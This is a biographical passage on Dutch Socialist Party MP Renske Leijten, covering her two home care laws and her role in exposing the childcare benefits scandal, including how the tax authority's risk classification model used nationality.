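# Renske Leijten's career in Dutch politics

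## From student activism to parliament, up to 2006

Renske Maria Leijten (born in Leiden on 17 March 1979) is a Dutch politician who represented the Socialist Party (SP) in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, from 30 November 2006 to 4 July 2023. The SP is a left-wing party that has never taken part in a national government. Leijten was its health care spokesperson until 2017. She became nationally prominent after that, when she helped to expose the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents for fraud. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

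An opposition MP has no ministry and usually no majority, so how much she can get done depends a good deal on her parliament's rules.

### How the Dutch parliament works

The Tweede Kamer, or House, has 150 seats, so a majority takes 76. The Eerste Kamer, or Senate, has 75. Members of the provincial councils elect the senators (Kiesraad, 2007). A bill has to pass both chambers, and the Senate can accept or reject it but not amend it.

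Seats in the House follow the national vote closely. The Staatscourant's *Proces-verbaal van de zitting van het centraal stembureau* (2010), the official record of the 2010 result in the government gazette, lists 9,416,001 valid votes for 150 seats, which gives a quota of just under 62,774 votes per seat. The SP's 924,696 votes contained fourteen full quotas, so it received fourteen seats. Six seats remained after all the full quotas had been filled. These went to the parties that would have the most votes per seat after receiving one more. The SP got one of them because it would still have 61,646 votes for each of its fifteen seats. A party needs only two thirds of one per cent of the vote to enter the House, which is why so many small parties sit there.

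Parties may file a different list of candidates in each of the country's nineteen electoral districts, but in 2010 they all filed the same names everywhere (Kiesraad, 2010). The Kiesraad uses the district totals to set one national result.

Each voter casts a preference vote for one person on one list. The vote counts first towards the party's seats. The party then fills those seats from the top of the list down, except that a candidate whose personal votes exceed a quarter of the quota (about 15,700 votes in 2010) moves ahead of colleagues higher on the list. Most people pick the first name. Emile Roemer, who led the SP in 2010, received 794,570 of its votes, roughly six in seven.

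A party's MPs in the House divide the policy fields among themselves. Its health care spokesperson speaks for the party on health care, which is called her portfolio. The role is not a government post and gives her no say over a ministry.

Any MP can put written questions to a minister, who has to answer them in public. This doesn't require a majority, so it suits a small party seeking information. A motion is a short text on which the House votes, usually asking the government to do something. It needs a majority to pass and does not bind the government in law, though ignoring one damages a minister politically. In February 2006, for instance, the House voted on a motion about squatting. That spring, ROOD, the SP's youth organisation, complained in its members' magazine that three parties with a majority between them wanted the housing minister to draft a ban.

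The most demanding tool is the initiative bill, which an MP introduces instead of the government. She drafts it, defends it in the House and then the Senate, and needs a majority in each. An opposition MP therefore has to win over parties that support the cabinet. Leijten eventually got two such bills passed, both on home care.

### The Socialist Party

The SP began in October 1971 as a Maoist splinter group, the Communist Party of the Netherlands/Marxist–Leninist, and took its present name the following year. It built local support by running general practitioners' surgeries, giving people advice and setting up action groups, with most success in Oss, a town in North Brabant. It won no seats in the House in five elections. In 1991 the party dropped the term Marxism–Leninism, in 1994 it won its first two seats under the slogan "Vote Against", and by 2002 it had nine. Since 1974, its elected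 representatives have kept their salaries only up to a fixed cap and paid the rest to the party.

Jan Marijnissen led the SP from 1988. The party's *Verslag van het 14e congres van de Socialistische Partij* (2006), the minutes of the congress that presented the candidates for that year's election, introduces him as a former metalworker and welder, a councillor, and the party's first member of a provincial council. Until 2002 even Labour, the main party of the Dutch left, voted against SP proposals as a matter of policy. Relations improved only after Labour suffered a heavy defeat and joined the SP in opposition.

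### Groningen, ROOD and The Hague

Leijten described how she came to this party in two interviews. One is a profile in the 2006 ROOD magazine, from when she chaired ROOD. The other is on the alumni pages of the University of Groningen and dates from 2021 or earlier. Both interviewers were friendly and the second account is a recollection, but the two agree on most points.

At sixteen, Leijten discovered the Italian war correspondent Oriana Fallaci's books on Vietnam, the civil war in Lebanon and the dictatorship in Greece, and wanted to do the same work. According to the profile in ROOD's magazine, she later found that she stood on the side of change rather than reporting. She studied political science in Amsterdam for a year. She told Plat in the alumni interview *It seemed only logical to me that people should be equal* that this did not work out, mostly because she had wanted to get away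 from home and had not managed to. She then moved to Groningen, in the far north, where she planned to combine Dutch with journalism but studied only Dutch while working part-time at the post office. She took from her studies the idea that form and content have to be one, in a political text as much as in a novel.

Leijten got her bachelor's degree in 2004 but never her master's. She finished the thesis twice, but it fell just short both times. By the second attempt she had moved west to work for Marijnissen. At the start of the interview, she is amused that a university that had not let her graduate now "wants to brag about me".

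At twenty, before she was a member, Leijten read the SP's statement of principles and agreed with it wholeheartedly. In 2006 she still had her copy, full of notes and exclamation marks. She joined on her own initiative, and then someone asked her to take part in one action, then another. She and her fellow activists campaigned against landlords and university administrators and filled buses for the protests against the war in Iraq. Asked why, she told Plat that it had seemed only logical that people should be equal, and that she cannot stand injustice. She also pointed to her parents, who worked for the Child Protection Council and ran a family care home. The household was not explicitly left-wing, but she learned there that government should protect the weakest. Privatisation, which she described as selling things that belong to everyone, made no sense to her.

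In both accounts, some fifteen years apart, Leijten expressed the conviction that circumstances make people. In 2006 she said that everything could have gone quite differently for her in other circumstances. In the later interview she thought that without the chance to go to The Hague, she would be teaching Dutch at a nice school in Groningen.

ROOD (the Dutch word for red) gave Leijten a national platform. It started on 1 May 1999 at an SP congress in Nijmegen, where a few dozen young members presented their plans with video, sketches and song. They wanted to train young people for the party and, within two years, make sure every young person in the country knew what the SP stood for. Its methods were cheerful and often cheeky. In 2000 a court fined one member, Driek van Vugt, 1,500 guilders for shouting abuse at the French president, Jacques Chirac, over nuclear tests. ROOD collected the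 money and delivered it to the justice authorities in loose one-guilder coins.

In June 2003 ROOD became a separate association, with its own statutes, board and paying members, and Van Vugt became its first chair. Leijten must have joined the board at about that time, since she had served on it for two years when she became chair in June 2005. When two SP members of the House called on students to squat empty offices until the government built affordable housing, ROOD responded by occupying buildings in nine cities. It also held a contest for the worst private landlord of the year and gathered more than 5,000 signatures against animal testing by the cosmetics firm L'Oréal. In 2005 it campaigned for a No in the referendum on the European Constitution, and the No side won. The SP was the only left-wing party in parliament to oppose the constitution. After the municipal elections of March 2006,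 33 ROOD members sat on local councils. These figures come from ROOD's own recruitment magazine, so they show the organisation at its best.

Two of the other four members of ROOD's board came, like Leijten, from the Groningen group. In 2005 she also joined the SP's party executive, and around the time she became ROOD's chair she started work as Marijnissen's personal assistant. By the spring of 2006 she was also high on her local branch's candidate list in Haarlem, although she told Plat that municipal politics had never been what drew her.

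Leijten says only that Marijnissen asked whether she would like to come to The Hague. She gives no date, and he may have meant the assistant's job rather than a seat. Either way, her career in national politics began when the party leader, who knew her work, brought her in, rather than with her own campaign for office.

She stayed on as chair until 2007. The SP cut its ties with ROOD in June 2021. According to the party's own magazine, the SP Tribune (2021), the SP had expelled six prominent members of a "communist platform", ROOD's members elected two of them to their board, and the new board would not distance itself from the platform. ROOD now belongs to a different party, the Revolutionary Socialist Party.

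### The 2006 election

On 30 June 2006 Prime Minister Jan Peter Balkenende offered his cabinet's resignation after the small liberal party D66 withdrew its support in a row over how the minister Rita Verdonk had treated the MP Ayaan Hirsi Ali. This brought the next election forward from May 2007 to 22 November 2006. The SP had just doubled its seats on local councils and entered the election with momentum.

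The Staatscourant's *Kandidatenlijsten verkiezing leden Tweede Kamer der Staten-Generaal* (2006), the official candidate lists, shows Leijten ninth for the SP, directly below Emile Roemer, a future leader. Marijnissen was first and Agnes Kant second. Ninth was a very good place for a 27-year-old assistant, because the SP already held nine seats and she could expect to get in even if the party gained none. Pieter Omtzigt, the Christian Democrat with whom she would later pursue the benefits scandal, was 37th on his party's list.

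In the 2006 election the SP gained sixteen seats, winning 25 in total with 16.6 per cent of the vote. This was its best result ever and made it the third-largest party in the House. Leijten received 4,791 votes, far too few to win a seat on her own, but her place on the party's list was high enough for her to be elected.

Despite its victory, the SP did not enter government. The Christian Democrats (CDA) had 41 seats and Labour 33, two short of a majority together. The SP had more than enough seats to make up the difference, but it could not settle its policy disagreements with the CDA. The other two parties also did not need it, because the ChristenUnie, a small Christian party with six seats, brought them to 80. Labour, the SP and the greens of GroenLinks had only 65 seats together, too few for a purely left-wing cabinet. On 22 February 2007 the CDA, Labour and the ChristenUnie formed a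 government, and the SP became the largest opposition party.

The Tweede Kamer's *Toespraak Voorzitter Bij het afscheid van Renske Leijten (SP)* (2023), the Speaker's address on her departure, quotes a remark Leijten made in 2006. She said that all the state's checks on people lead to "organised distrust", and that government ought to start again from people's good intentions. The remark shows that she was making this complaint early in her career, but the Speaker chose it in 2023, when the benefits scandal was widely known, so it is limited evidence that she foresaw the scandal.

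### Six candidacies

Leijten stood for the House six times. The Staatscourant confirms her place on the 2006 list, and the Staatscourant of June 2010 confirms all of the 2010 figures.

| Election | Place on SP list | Personal votes | SP seats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 9 | 4,791 | 25 | Won a seat |
| 2010 | 4 | 41,115 | 15 | Won a seat |
| 2012 | 2 | 69,146 | 15 | Won a seat |
| 2017 | 2 | 57,956 | 14 | Won a seat |
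| 2021 | 2 | 143,924 | 9 | Won a seat |
| 2023 | 50 | 6,960 | 5 | No seat |

In 2010 she won more votes than anyone on the list except Roemer, including the two men placed above her, Harry van Bommel (15,956 votes) and Jan de Wit (12,555). Two thirds of De Wit's votes came from the Maastricht district, while hers came from all over the country, with only 2,995 from her home district of Haarlem. Part of her result was probably due to her being the highest-placed woman on the list. On the Labour and VVD lists that year, the highest-placed woman also finished second to the leader. Her position may also have helped her in 2012 and 2017, when she stood directly behind Roemer.

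That explanation does not work for 2021. By then a woman, Lilian Marijnissen, led the list, and Leijten's personal vote more than doubled even though the party lost five of its fourteen seats. The benefits scandal, over which the cabinet had resigned two months before the election, is a much likelier explanation.

Leijten gave up her seat in July 2023, though the SP stressed in its farewell notice that she would remain active in the party. In that year's election she stood fiftieth on its list as a *lijstduwer* (literally "list pusher"), a well-known person who stands at the bottom of a list to attract votes without seeking a seat. Dutch parties often do this. In 2006, for example, the last two names on the Party for the Animals' list were the novelist Jan Wolkers and the comedian Kees van Kooten. Leijten received 6,960 votes. The SP lost four of its nine seats, and Dutch News' *‘Street fighter’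 Jimmy Dijk succeeds Marijnissen as SP leader* (2023) dates the start of the party's decline to 2006, the year she entered parliament.

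## Health care spokesperson and two home care laws, 2006 to 2017

Weeks after Leijten entered the House, the Social Support Act (Wmo) took effect, making municipalities responsible for household help for people who cannot keep house on their own because of old age, illness or disability. Leijten's two initiative laws both deal with how municipalities buy this help and what they pay for it.

### How tendering pushed down pay

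In the Senate's debate on the SP's home care bills, the Labour senator Kim Putters described how the Wmo had replaced citizens' right to care with a municipal duty to compensate them for whatever kept them from taking part in society (Eerste Kamer, *Wijziging Wmo*, 2012). Municipalities had a great deal of freedom in deciding how to do this. People first had to look for a solution themselves, then ask family, friends and neighbours, and could turn to the municipality only after that.

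Municipalities mostly hired companies to do the work. The government told them that European law required a full public tender, in which a municipality publishes its requirements in advance and any company that thinks it can meet them may bid. In a later House debate, the Tweede Kamer's *Basistarief huishoudelijke verzorging* (2013), Leijten explained that if one bidder offers to do the work for 17 euros an hour, the price becomes 17 euros. Some companies then recover the difference by cutting the service, the cover for sick colleagues or their workers' pay.

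Prices dropped sharply in 2007. According to Labour's Agnes Wolbert, in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanbesteding huishoudelijke verzorging* (2012), most of the women working in home care ended up considerably worse off. She said the work was too heavy to do full-time for long, and that part-time pay was not enough to live on. Many clients lost the helper they knew. Some had to accept an "alfahulp", a helper whom the client employs, and often didn't realise that they had become employers. The government later barred care companies from using this arrangement.

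Leijten said in 2013 that carers were losing 30 per cent of their pay, or 200 to 300 euros a month, but gave no source. *Wet basistarieven HH en Wet aanbesteden HH in de Wmo* (2012), by the municipalities' association VNG, cited a trade union survey in which the average price of simple household help had recovered to about 22 euros an hour. VNG doubted that low prices were still a problem, but an average doesn't show what the cheapest municipalities paid.

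Leijten also argued that household help was a form of care, because a helper who comes every week can notice that a client is getting worse and warn someone. In her view, a municipality that bought it as cleaning was buying the wrong service.

### Three bills in the Senate

Agnes Kant, Leijten's predecessor on this subject, introduced three initiative bills on 22 February 2008. The tariff bill (number 31347) obliged municipalities to set a minimum price for household help. The tender bill (31353) stated that they did not have to hold a tender. The funding bill (31375) barred them from spending the money they received for household help on anything else.

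The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen* (2010) shows that the House passed the funding bill on 20 May 2010 with the votes of the SP, Labour, GroenLinks, the Party for the Animals, the anti-immigration PVV and the independent MP Rita Verdonk. Kant said she would gladly defend it in the Senate, but an election was weeks away and she then left the House. Leijten took over all three bills, which came before the Senate in March 2012, four years after Kant introduced them.

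| Bill | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tariffs, 20 March | PVV, Labour, GroenLinks, SP, Party for the Animals, OSF, 50PLUS | VVD, CDA, ChristenUnie, SGP, D66 | Adopted |
| Earmarked funding, 20 March | PVV, SP, Party for the Animals, OSF, 50PLUS | VVD, Labour, ChristenUnie, SGP, CDA, D66, GroenLinks | Rejected |
| No duty to tender, 17 April | Labour, PVV, SP, GroenLinks, 50PLUS, Party for the Animals | VVD, ChristenUnie, SGP, D66, CDA | Adopted |

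Leijten won two votes against both parties then in government, the CDA and the right-wing liberal VVD. To win, she needed support from the PVV as well as the left.

The main objection to the tariff bill was that it was superfluous. In the Eerste Kamer's *Stemmingen* (2012) for 20 March, Flierman of the CDA, who also spoke for the ChristenUnie and the orthodox Protestant SGP, accepted Leijten's assurance that councils would remain free to choose the level of the tariff. But he said councils could already do that, and asked why a law was needed. He also objected on principle that the Wmo was based on trust in local democracy, and he thought all three bills showed the opposite attitude. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, had made the same criticism. The SP answered that councils could decide most things, but that parliament sometimes had to set the conditions for good care.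 The VNG expected higher costs for municipalities and for clients, whose own contributions depended on the price.

Putters accepted that parliament should protect a low-paid workforce, which was why Labour supported the tariff bill, but he opposed earmarking. The Eerste Kamer's *Stemmingen* (2012) on the funding bill records his reasons, which he gave on behalf of GroenLinks as well. He said earmarking went against the freedom that the Wmo gave municipalities, would create paperwork, and would not guarantee that the money reached the most vulnerable. He worried more that the government would provide too little money than that municipalities would misspend it. The PVV replied that the bill would stop councils from spending care money on paving stones, lamp posts or Amsterdam's new metro line. The bill failed without the votes of Labour and GroenLinks, which had both voted for it in the House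 two years earlier.

### Care or cleaning?

The Senate had also planned to vote on the tender bill on 20 March. The Eerste Kamer's *Stemmingen* (2012) on that item records that Putters asked for a delay. He wanted to hear Leijten's reply first because the government had just called the bill *contra legem*, contrary to higher law.

European procurement rules divided services into two groups. Commercial services such as cleaning buildings fell under the strict "2A" regime, which required a full tender. Social services such as health care fell under the lighter "2B" regime, which allowed a municipality to work out the terms together with several providers. The dispute was about which group household help belonged to. A department of the European Commission had written that it was mostly 2A.

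In *Brief van het lid van de Tweede Kamer der Staten-Generaal*, Leijten (2012) answered on 27 March that the bill neither banned tenders nor changed the European rules. The bill clarified that municipalities could meet their duties under the Wmo without a 2A tender, provided they described household help as the social service it was. She pointed out that the state secretary for health, Marlies Veldhuijzen van Zanten of the CDA, had herself written that the classification depended on how the municipality described the job. Leijten conceded that a conflict with European law was possible if a municipality did not describe the work as care and companies in other countries were interested in the contract.

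Her opponents thought the bill went further than this explanation. Under its text, the municipality was "not obliged" to hold a tender, with no conditions attached. D66 objected in the Eerste Kamer's *Stemmingen* (2012) for 17 April that nothing in this wording limited the exemption to 2B services, and that the Netherlands risked a fine. Flierman told her that the clause broke European law if it meant what it said, and that a letter from the government would be enough if it only clarified what municipalities could already do.

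The argument was good, and Leijten's careful reading of her own bill strengthened its second half. But the government had had years to send such a letter. By her account, its guidance to municipalities had consistently described the strict procedure, and it had forwarded the Commission department's view to them without comment. Labour and GroenLinks voted for the bill largely because it made clear that household help was more than cleaning. The PVV voted for it because the party wanted less European interference.

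### The missing signature

A bill that has passed both chambers becomes law only after the monarch signs it and a minister or state secretary countersigns it, taking responsibility for it. The countersignature is seldom a problem with a government bill, because the government wanted the law, but an initiative bill can leave a cabinet with a law it opposed in both chambers.

Veldhuijzen van Zanten signed the tariff law on 21 May but did not sign the tender law. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2012), dated 29 May, she explained that the cabinet first wanted the European Commission's opinion. She wrote that the cabinet could not approve a law that conflicted with European law, because a municipality following it might lose in court. The VNG had asked for certainty in advance. By then the cabinet was a caretaker government, with elections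 due in September.

When the House debated this on 6 June, Leijten called the plan dangerous and highly inappropriate. It was dangerous, she argued, because it would set a precedent. The Commission can take a member state to the European Court over a law, but it has no role in approving laws before they take effect. The plan was inappropriate because the ministry had always regarded household help as cleaning and would describe it that way in Brussels, after parliament had decided that it was care. She had reason to expect a bad answer, because according to D66's Pia Dijkstra, the Commission had looked at the question in 2010 and seen a real risk of conflict.

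The CDA's Uitslag asked who would pay the fines and whether the SP had money set aside for the municipalities. Leijten replied that a fine would take four or five years to arrive, which left time to change the law. She also said that signing the law would protect municipalities, because the Commission would then have to proceed against the Dutch state, rather than a municipality that had not held a tender having to face the Commission alone. She added that no foreign company had bid for this work in five years.

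Most of the debate was about procedure, and on that even some opponents of Leijten's law supported her. The ChristenUnie and D66 had voted against it, but the ChristenUnie wanted the cabinet to sign it, and D66 said the cabinet should do so if the House did not want the Commission involved. The VVD did not understand why the state secretary had gone to the Commission. It said that if she thought the law was bad, she should say so and refuse to sign, and then the House could debate that. Labour spoke of obstruction. The PVV told her to sign before the debate was over, if possible, and only the CDA defended her.

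Leijten objected when Dijkstra referred to an "SP initiative", because a majority of parliament had adopted the law and Leijten had defended it in the Senate on behalf of the whole House. The Speaker said Leijten was right.

Leijten accepted that the cabinet could decide whether to countersign a law, and said that the constitutional revision of 1983 had confirmed this. But she held that by convention the cabinet signs unless it can show that the law conflicts with higher law. Refusals are very rare. Dijkstra had heard of only three earlier cases in Dutch parliamentary history, though she did not name them.

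State secretary Veldhuijzen van Zanten told the House that she had never refused to sign and had only wanted to give municipalities practical information. If a majority thought the question to the Commission unnecessary, she would sign. Leijten confirmed that she had heard this correctly, then asked her, on behalf of what Leijten called an ample majority, to drop the request and propose at that Friday's cabinet meeting that the cabinet sign the law. Veldhuijzen van Zanten agreed, and the debate ended without a motion.

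Queen Beatrix and Veldhuijzen van Zanten signed the law on 25 June. The Staatsblad, the official bulletin of acts, published the *Wet van 25 juni 2012* (2012) on 6 July, which put it into force on 1 October. The law allows a municipality to choose whatever form of contract it thinks suitable and removes its duty to leave household help to outside providers as far as possible.

Leijten had won the argument about parliament's rights, but the European law question remained unsettled. The VNG welcomed the extra freedom but would have preferred to hear from the Commission. It told its members that only a European Court ruling could give certainty, and that until the government provided more clarity, it could not promise that skipping a tender was safe.

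### Did the tariff law work?

The tariff law took effect on 1 September 2012. The Staatsblad's *Wet van 21 mei 2012* (2012) requires each municipal council to set basic tariffs that reflect the real cost of household help and allow companies to employ staff on terms that fit the skills required. The municipality must respect these tariffs when it signs a contract.

The law sets no amount and does not define a real cost. The PVV's Fleur Agema recalled that in Kant's original version the national health care authority would have set the tariffs, but the final text left this to councils. The VNG suggested several methods to its members, including taking the lowest price in the current contracts and adding inflation, as long as the council could justify the result. A council that used this method could easily carry over the low prices the law was supposed to end. Existing contracts were also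 exempt until they expired.

Leijten soon concluded that many municipalities were ignoring the law. *Interpellatievragen van het lid Leijten (SP)* (Leijten, 2013) contains her fifteen questions to the new state secretary, Martin van Rijn, for an interpellation, a debate in which an MP calls a member of the government to account on one subject. In the debate on 16 January, she listed the loss of 600 jobs in Rotterdam, 500 in Emmen, more than 1,000 in Friesland and 300 in Gorinchem, with another 700 under threat in Tilburg.

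Van Rijn could not say how many municipalities had bought household help under the new law, but he gave Leijten a few examples in *Interpellatie vragen van het lid Leijten (SP)*. Rotterdam had set 20.27 euros an hour for basic help and 24 euros for the more demanding kind. The Hague was considering 20.95 and 22.15. Emmen, in the north-east, had a basic rate of 15.85 euros (Leijten's question had 15.58), but it paid companies 17.70 or 21.50, depending on whether the helper also had to watch for problems. Because fourteen companies had bid there, Van Rijn inferred that the price was not unreasonable.

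This inference is weak. Leijten's complaint was that companies will bid low and make their workers bear the cost. She said that 15.58 euros would leave a carer below the minimum wage after the employer's costs. Even Van Rijn admitted to frowning at Emmen's figure, and D66 called it unrealistic. Emmen paid more, which is reassuring for its carers, but it also means that the minimum the law required there was too low to protect anyone.

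Van Rijn nevertheless thought the law was working. He complimented Leijten on it and said that every municipality now had to think about a fair price, which prevented a race to the bottom. He declined to issue national rules for calculating that price because he considered them premature, and promised to check at the end of 2013.

Leijten wanted more than that and put forward two motions. In the first, she asked the government to annul, as a last resort, the local rules of municipalities that broke the law. Van Rijn called it superfluous, since he already had that power and would use it if necessary. The second would have made all councils base their tariffs on the quality standards that municipalities, employers and client organisations had agreed in 2009. He replied that the standards bound the companies but not the councils. The House rejected both motions on 22 January. According to the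 Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen interpellatie-Leijten* (2013), the SP, PVV, GroenLinks, 50PLUS and the Party for the Animals supported both, and the SGP joined them on the first. Labour, now in government with the VVD, voted against both.

A court soon sided with Leijten on another point. Emmen offered a general cleaning service first and considered individual help only if that was not enough. In January, Leijten said that this broke the Wmo, and Van Rijn disagreed. By mid-March a court had ruled against the scheme, though the ruling did not concern the tariff. Leijten then asked whether Van Rijn's January statement had been wrong (Leijten and Van Rijn, 2013, *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP)*; Tweede Kamer, 2013).

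Van Rijn reported on the promised check in March 2014, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2014). Researchers had interviewed people involved in setting the tariffs for 24 buyers of household help. All said that the law was workable and that they applied it. Councils set the tariffs on time, and most buyers used the lighter 2B procedure, which Leijten had recommended. The researchers had the impression that contract prices usually ended up above the basic tariff.

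These results show that municipalities followed the procedure, but not what happened to carers' pay. The researchers asked the people who set the tariffs, and the letter has no wage figures. If most contracts were above the minimum anyway, the minimum's effect is also hard to judge.

Van Rijn wrote that the bill for a new Wmo, planned for 2015, would continue in the same spirit. It had a clause to keep the price of a service in proportion to the quality the municipality demanded. The clause was broader than Leijten's law, which covered only household help, but, as he described it, less specific about wages.

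By then the larger threat to home carers was the loss of working hours, which a minimum hourly price could not prevent. In December 2012 the Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport had sent municipalities a letter, *Kwaliteit hulp bij het huishouden* (2012), reminding them of Leijten's laws and telling them that the new coalition planned to restrict household help to people who really needed it and could neither arrange nor pay for it themselves. GroenLinks put the planned cut at 75 per cent of the budget, and Agema expected it to eliminate about 58,000 jobs.

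### Compulsory care and the national health care fund

Leijten's favourite memory of lawmaking also dates from 2012 and involves Veldhuijzen van Zanten. It concerns a government bill on compulsory care for older and disabled people. In her farewell letter, in the Tweede Kamer's *Afscheid van mevrouw Leijten (SP)*, she recalled that everyone knew staff in understaffed homes put drops of Haldol, a sedating antipsychotic, in residents' tea and tied people down at night. She feared that the bill would make these practices legal. Together with academics and the VVD's Tamara van Ark, she argued that compulsory care is a deprivation of liberty, so staff should use it only when necessary and as briefly as possible.

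As Leijten recalled eleven years later, Veldhuijzen van Zanten had been a nursing home doctor and knew that the MPs were right. After their first round of speeches, the state secretary put aside her officials' prepared answers and said that she wanted to take the bill back to the ministry. Some people laughed at her, and care managers complained about the delay. She then rewrote the bill along the lines the MPs had asked for. Leijten would not vouch for how well homes followed the law or inspectors enforced it. Her story is still an unusual one for an opposition politician to tell, since it reflects best on a CDA state secretary with whom she had clashed over a signature in the year of the debate.

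Leijten's largest ambition in health care was a *Nationaal ZorgFonds*, a single public fund to replace the competing private health insurers. The SP campaigned for the plan, which extended her objection to tendering in home care, that competition was the wrong way to organise care, to the whole system. At her farewell, the Speaker cited it as proof that she offered alternatives as well as criticism, and recalled her attacks on bonuses, on care managers' salaries and on treating care as a product. The SP never found a majority to abolish the existing insurance system, and the private insurers were still in place when Leijten moved to the finance portfolio in 2017.

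## Finance spokesperson and the childcare benefits scandal, 2017 to January 2021

After the March 2017 election, Leijten moved from health care to finance and European affairs. Her first big subject was tax. The new cabinet of the VVD, CDA, D66 and ChristenUnie wanted to abolish the dividend tax, a levy on the profits that companies pay out to shareholders, to attract head offices. In *Motie van het lid Leijten c.s.* (2017), which she tabled with Henk Nijboer of Labour and Bart Snels of GroenLinks, Leijten asked for an independent study of how abolishing the tax would affect the real economy.

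She later told the tax publisher Nextens that the case for abolition was a form of blackmail. If a tax had to go because companies might otherwise stay away, she asked, why not abolish the tax on profits too? By then Unilever had called off its move to the Netherlands, and the cabinet eventually kept the tax. Leijten supported another part of the same bill, a tax on interest, royalties and dividends flowing to tax havens. She expected it to raise no money, because companies would switch to another country, but thought it would make the Netherlands itself less of a tax haven.

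In *Motie van het lid Leijten* (2018), she asked the government for a wealth tax. She argued that the richest tenth of households owned more than two thirds of Dutch wealth, while, on average, the bottom 60 per cent owed more than they owned.

Leijten began working on childcare benefit because her new portfolio also covered the tax authority, which pays out benefits as well as collecting taxes.

### How small mistakes became large debts

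Childcare benefit, introduced in 2005, covers part of parents' childcare costs. About 583,000 households receive it. The Ministry of Social Affairs sets the conditions, and the tax authority pays the money and recovers it where necessary. The authority pays in advance, usually before anyone has checked the claim, so a parent who turns out not to qualify has to pay back money she has already spent. The advances can reach tens of thousands of euros.

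The Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the report of the questioning committee on which Leijten later sat, explains why the law made no allowance for hard cases. In 2004 the Council of State advised the cabinet to let the tax authority depart from the rules in distressing or unforeseen circumstances. The cabinet refused, arguing that a service making so many payments had to run like a machine and that exceptions would disrupt it. The Tweede Kamer considered adding a clause to allow exceptions but passed the law without one.

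The tax authority then applied this law on an "all or nothing" basis. Parents have to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If there was a problem with that contribution or with the paperwork, a parent could lose the benefit for the whole period, rather than just the disputed amount. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld this reading of the law until 23 October 2019.

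Some parents also got the label "intent or gross negligence", which meant they could not repay in instalments. Leijten asked the state secretary why most people had got it. The state secretary replied that they had not responded to a request for information or had not supplied what the tax authority asked for.

### The group investigations

From about 2011 the tax authority focused increasingly on fraud, partly because of political pressure. That pressure grew after the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and took them home.

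In 2013 the tax authority set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a team that looked for the organisers of such schemes and mostly investigated childcare businesses. Once the team suspected a business, the tax authority treated the parents who used it as a group, which officials called the "80/20" approach. They accepted the risk of harming honest parents, who had no way to avoid this treatment.

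The best-known case, CAF 11, concerned a childminding agency in Eindhoven. In 2014 the tax authority stopped childcare benefits for more than 200 of the agency's customers. In total, the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud between 2005 and 2019.

### What the risk classification model did

A CAF investigation began with a suspicion about a business, while the risk classification model, which the tax authority also started using around 2013, scored individual applications. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) gives the fullest account of the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, completed in July 2020.

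Staff trained the model on about 30,000 past applications that they knew to be correct or incorrect. It started with a hundred possible indicators and kept the twenty or so that best told the two kinds apart. One indicator was the distance between a family's home and the childcare. The training produced a scorecard that assigned points to each indicator. Every month the model used this scorecard to give each new application or change a risk score between 0 and 1. An application had to score on several indicators to rank near the top.

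Staff manually checked the hundred applications with the highest scores. The tax authority also described the rule as a threshold, under which staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring ones below it. Staff could not see which indicators had produced the score. They looked through the application, telephoned the parent or asked for documents, and payment could be delayed during the check. If they approved the claim, the parent received the money with any arrears. Otherwise, they changed or rejected the claim.

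A parent might have to prove her claim to an official who did not know why the model had selected her. The model did not itself label anyone a fraudster or order repayment.

One of the model's indicators was nationality, which distinguished only between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and gave the latter a higher score. Dutch citizens with a second passport counted as Dutch. The tax authority had included the indicator because it had seen many unjustified claims from people with no ties to the country. However, foreigners have a legal right to the benefit if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, and the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could document the use of nationality from March 2016 to October 2018, though the tax authority dated it back to 2013. The indicator disappeared from the scorecard once retraining showed that it no longer predicted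 errors.

In the House in January 2021, the VVD's Klaas Dijkhoff explained how such a system can confirm its own bias, using people from Brabant who celebrate carnival as an example. If officials check one group more often, they find more mistakes in that group, and membership of the group then becomes a good predictor in the model. The indicator eventually dropped out of the model, which suggests that any such effect here was too weak to keep it there.

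When looking for organised fraud, staff requested data on everyone connected with a suspect business, including their nationalities and any second nationalities. They treated a group of mostly one nationality as a possible sign of fraud. In two cases in 2014, they requested data on all applicants of one nationality, covering 6,047 Ghanaians in one case and 363 Bulgarians in the other.

The data protection authority found three breaches of privacy law. The tax authority had kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens without needing them, used nationality in the model, and used nationality to look for organised fraud. The data protection authority judged the last two discriminatory as well, because the tax authority had treated comparable applicants differently without an objective justification. It did not call this ethnic profiling in the legal sense, because the tax authority held no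 data on ethnicity.

Even people who knew the scandal well confused the two systems. In the January 2021 debate, Farid Azarkan of DENK, a party that campaigns against discrimination, linked the model to dual nationality, which the model never used (Tweede Kamer, *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag*).

### Who exposed the scandal

Parents had been fighting the tax authority for years, and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, had taken their cases to court, before the House took much interest. Nextens reported that in 2016 the Eindhoven agency discovered that the tax authority was recording parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere complained after half its parents lost their benefit, almost all of them of foreign origin. When the data protection authority asked about this in 2017, the tax authority denied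 having data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants. It did not admit that its answer was wrong until April 2019.

The National Ombudsman published a critical report on CAF 11 in August 2017, and the Children's Ombudsman wrote to the tax authority in July 2018 that many families had got into trouble. Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws investigated. Officials leaked documents, without which some parents could not have given the court a complete file.

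In the House, the CDA's Pieter Omtzigt was ahead of Leijten. *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Omtzigt and Snel, 2019) records his questions about CAF 11 to the state secretary for finance, Menno Snel of D66, on 25 February 2019. In a second set of questions, Omtzigt (2019) confronted Snel with the Children's Ombudsman's letter.

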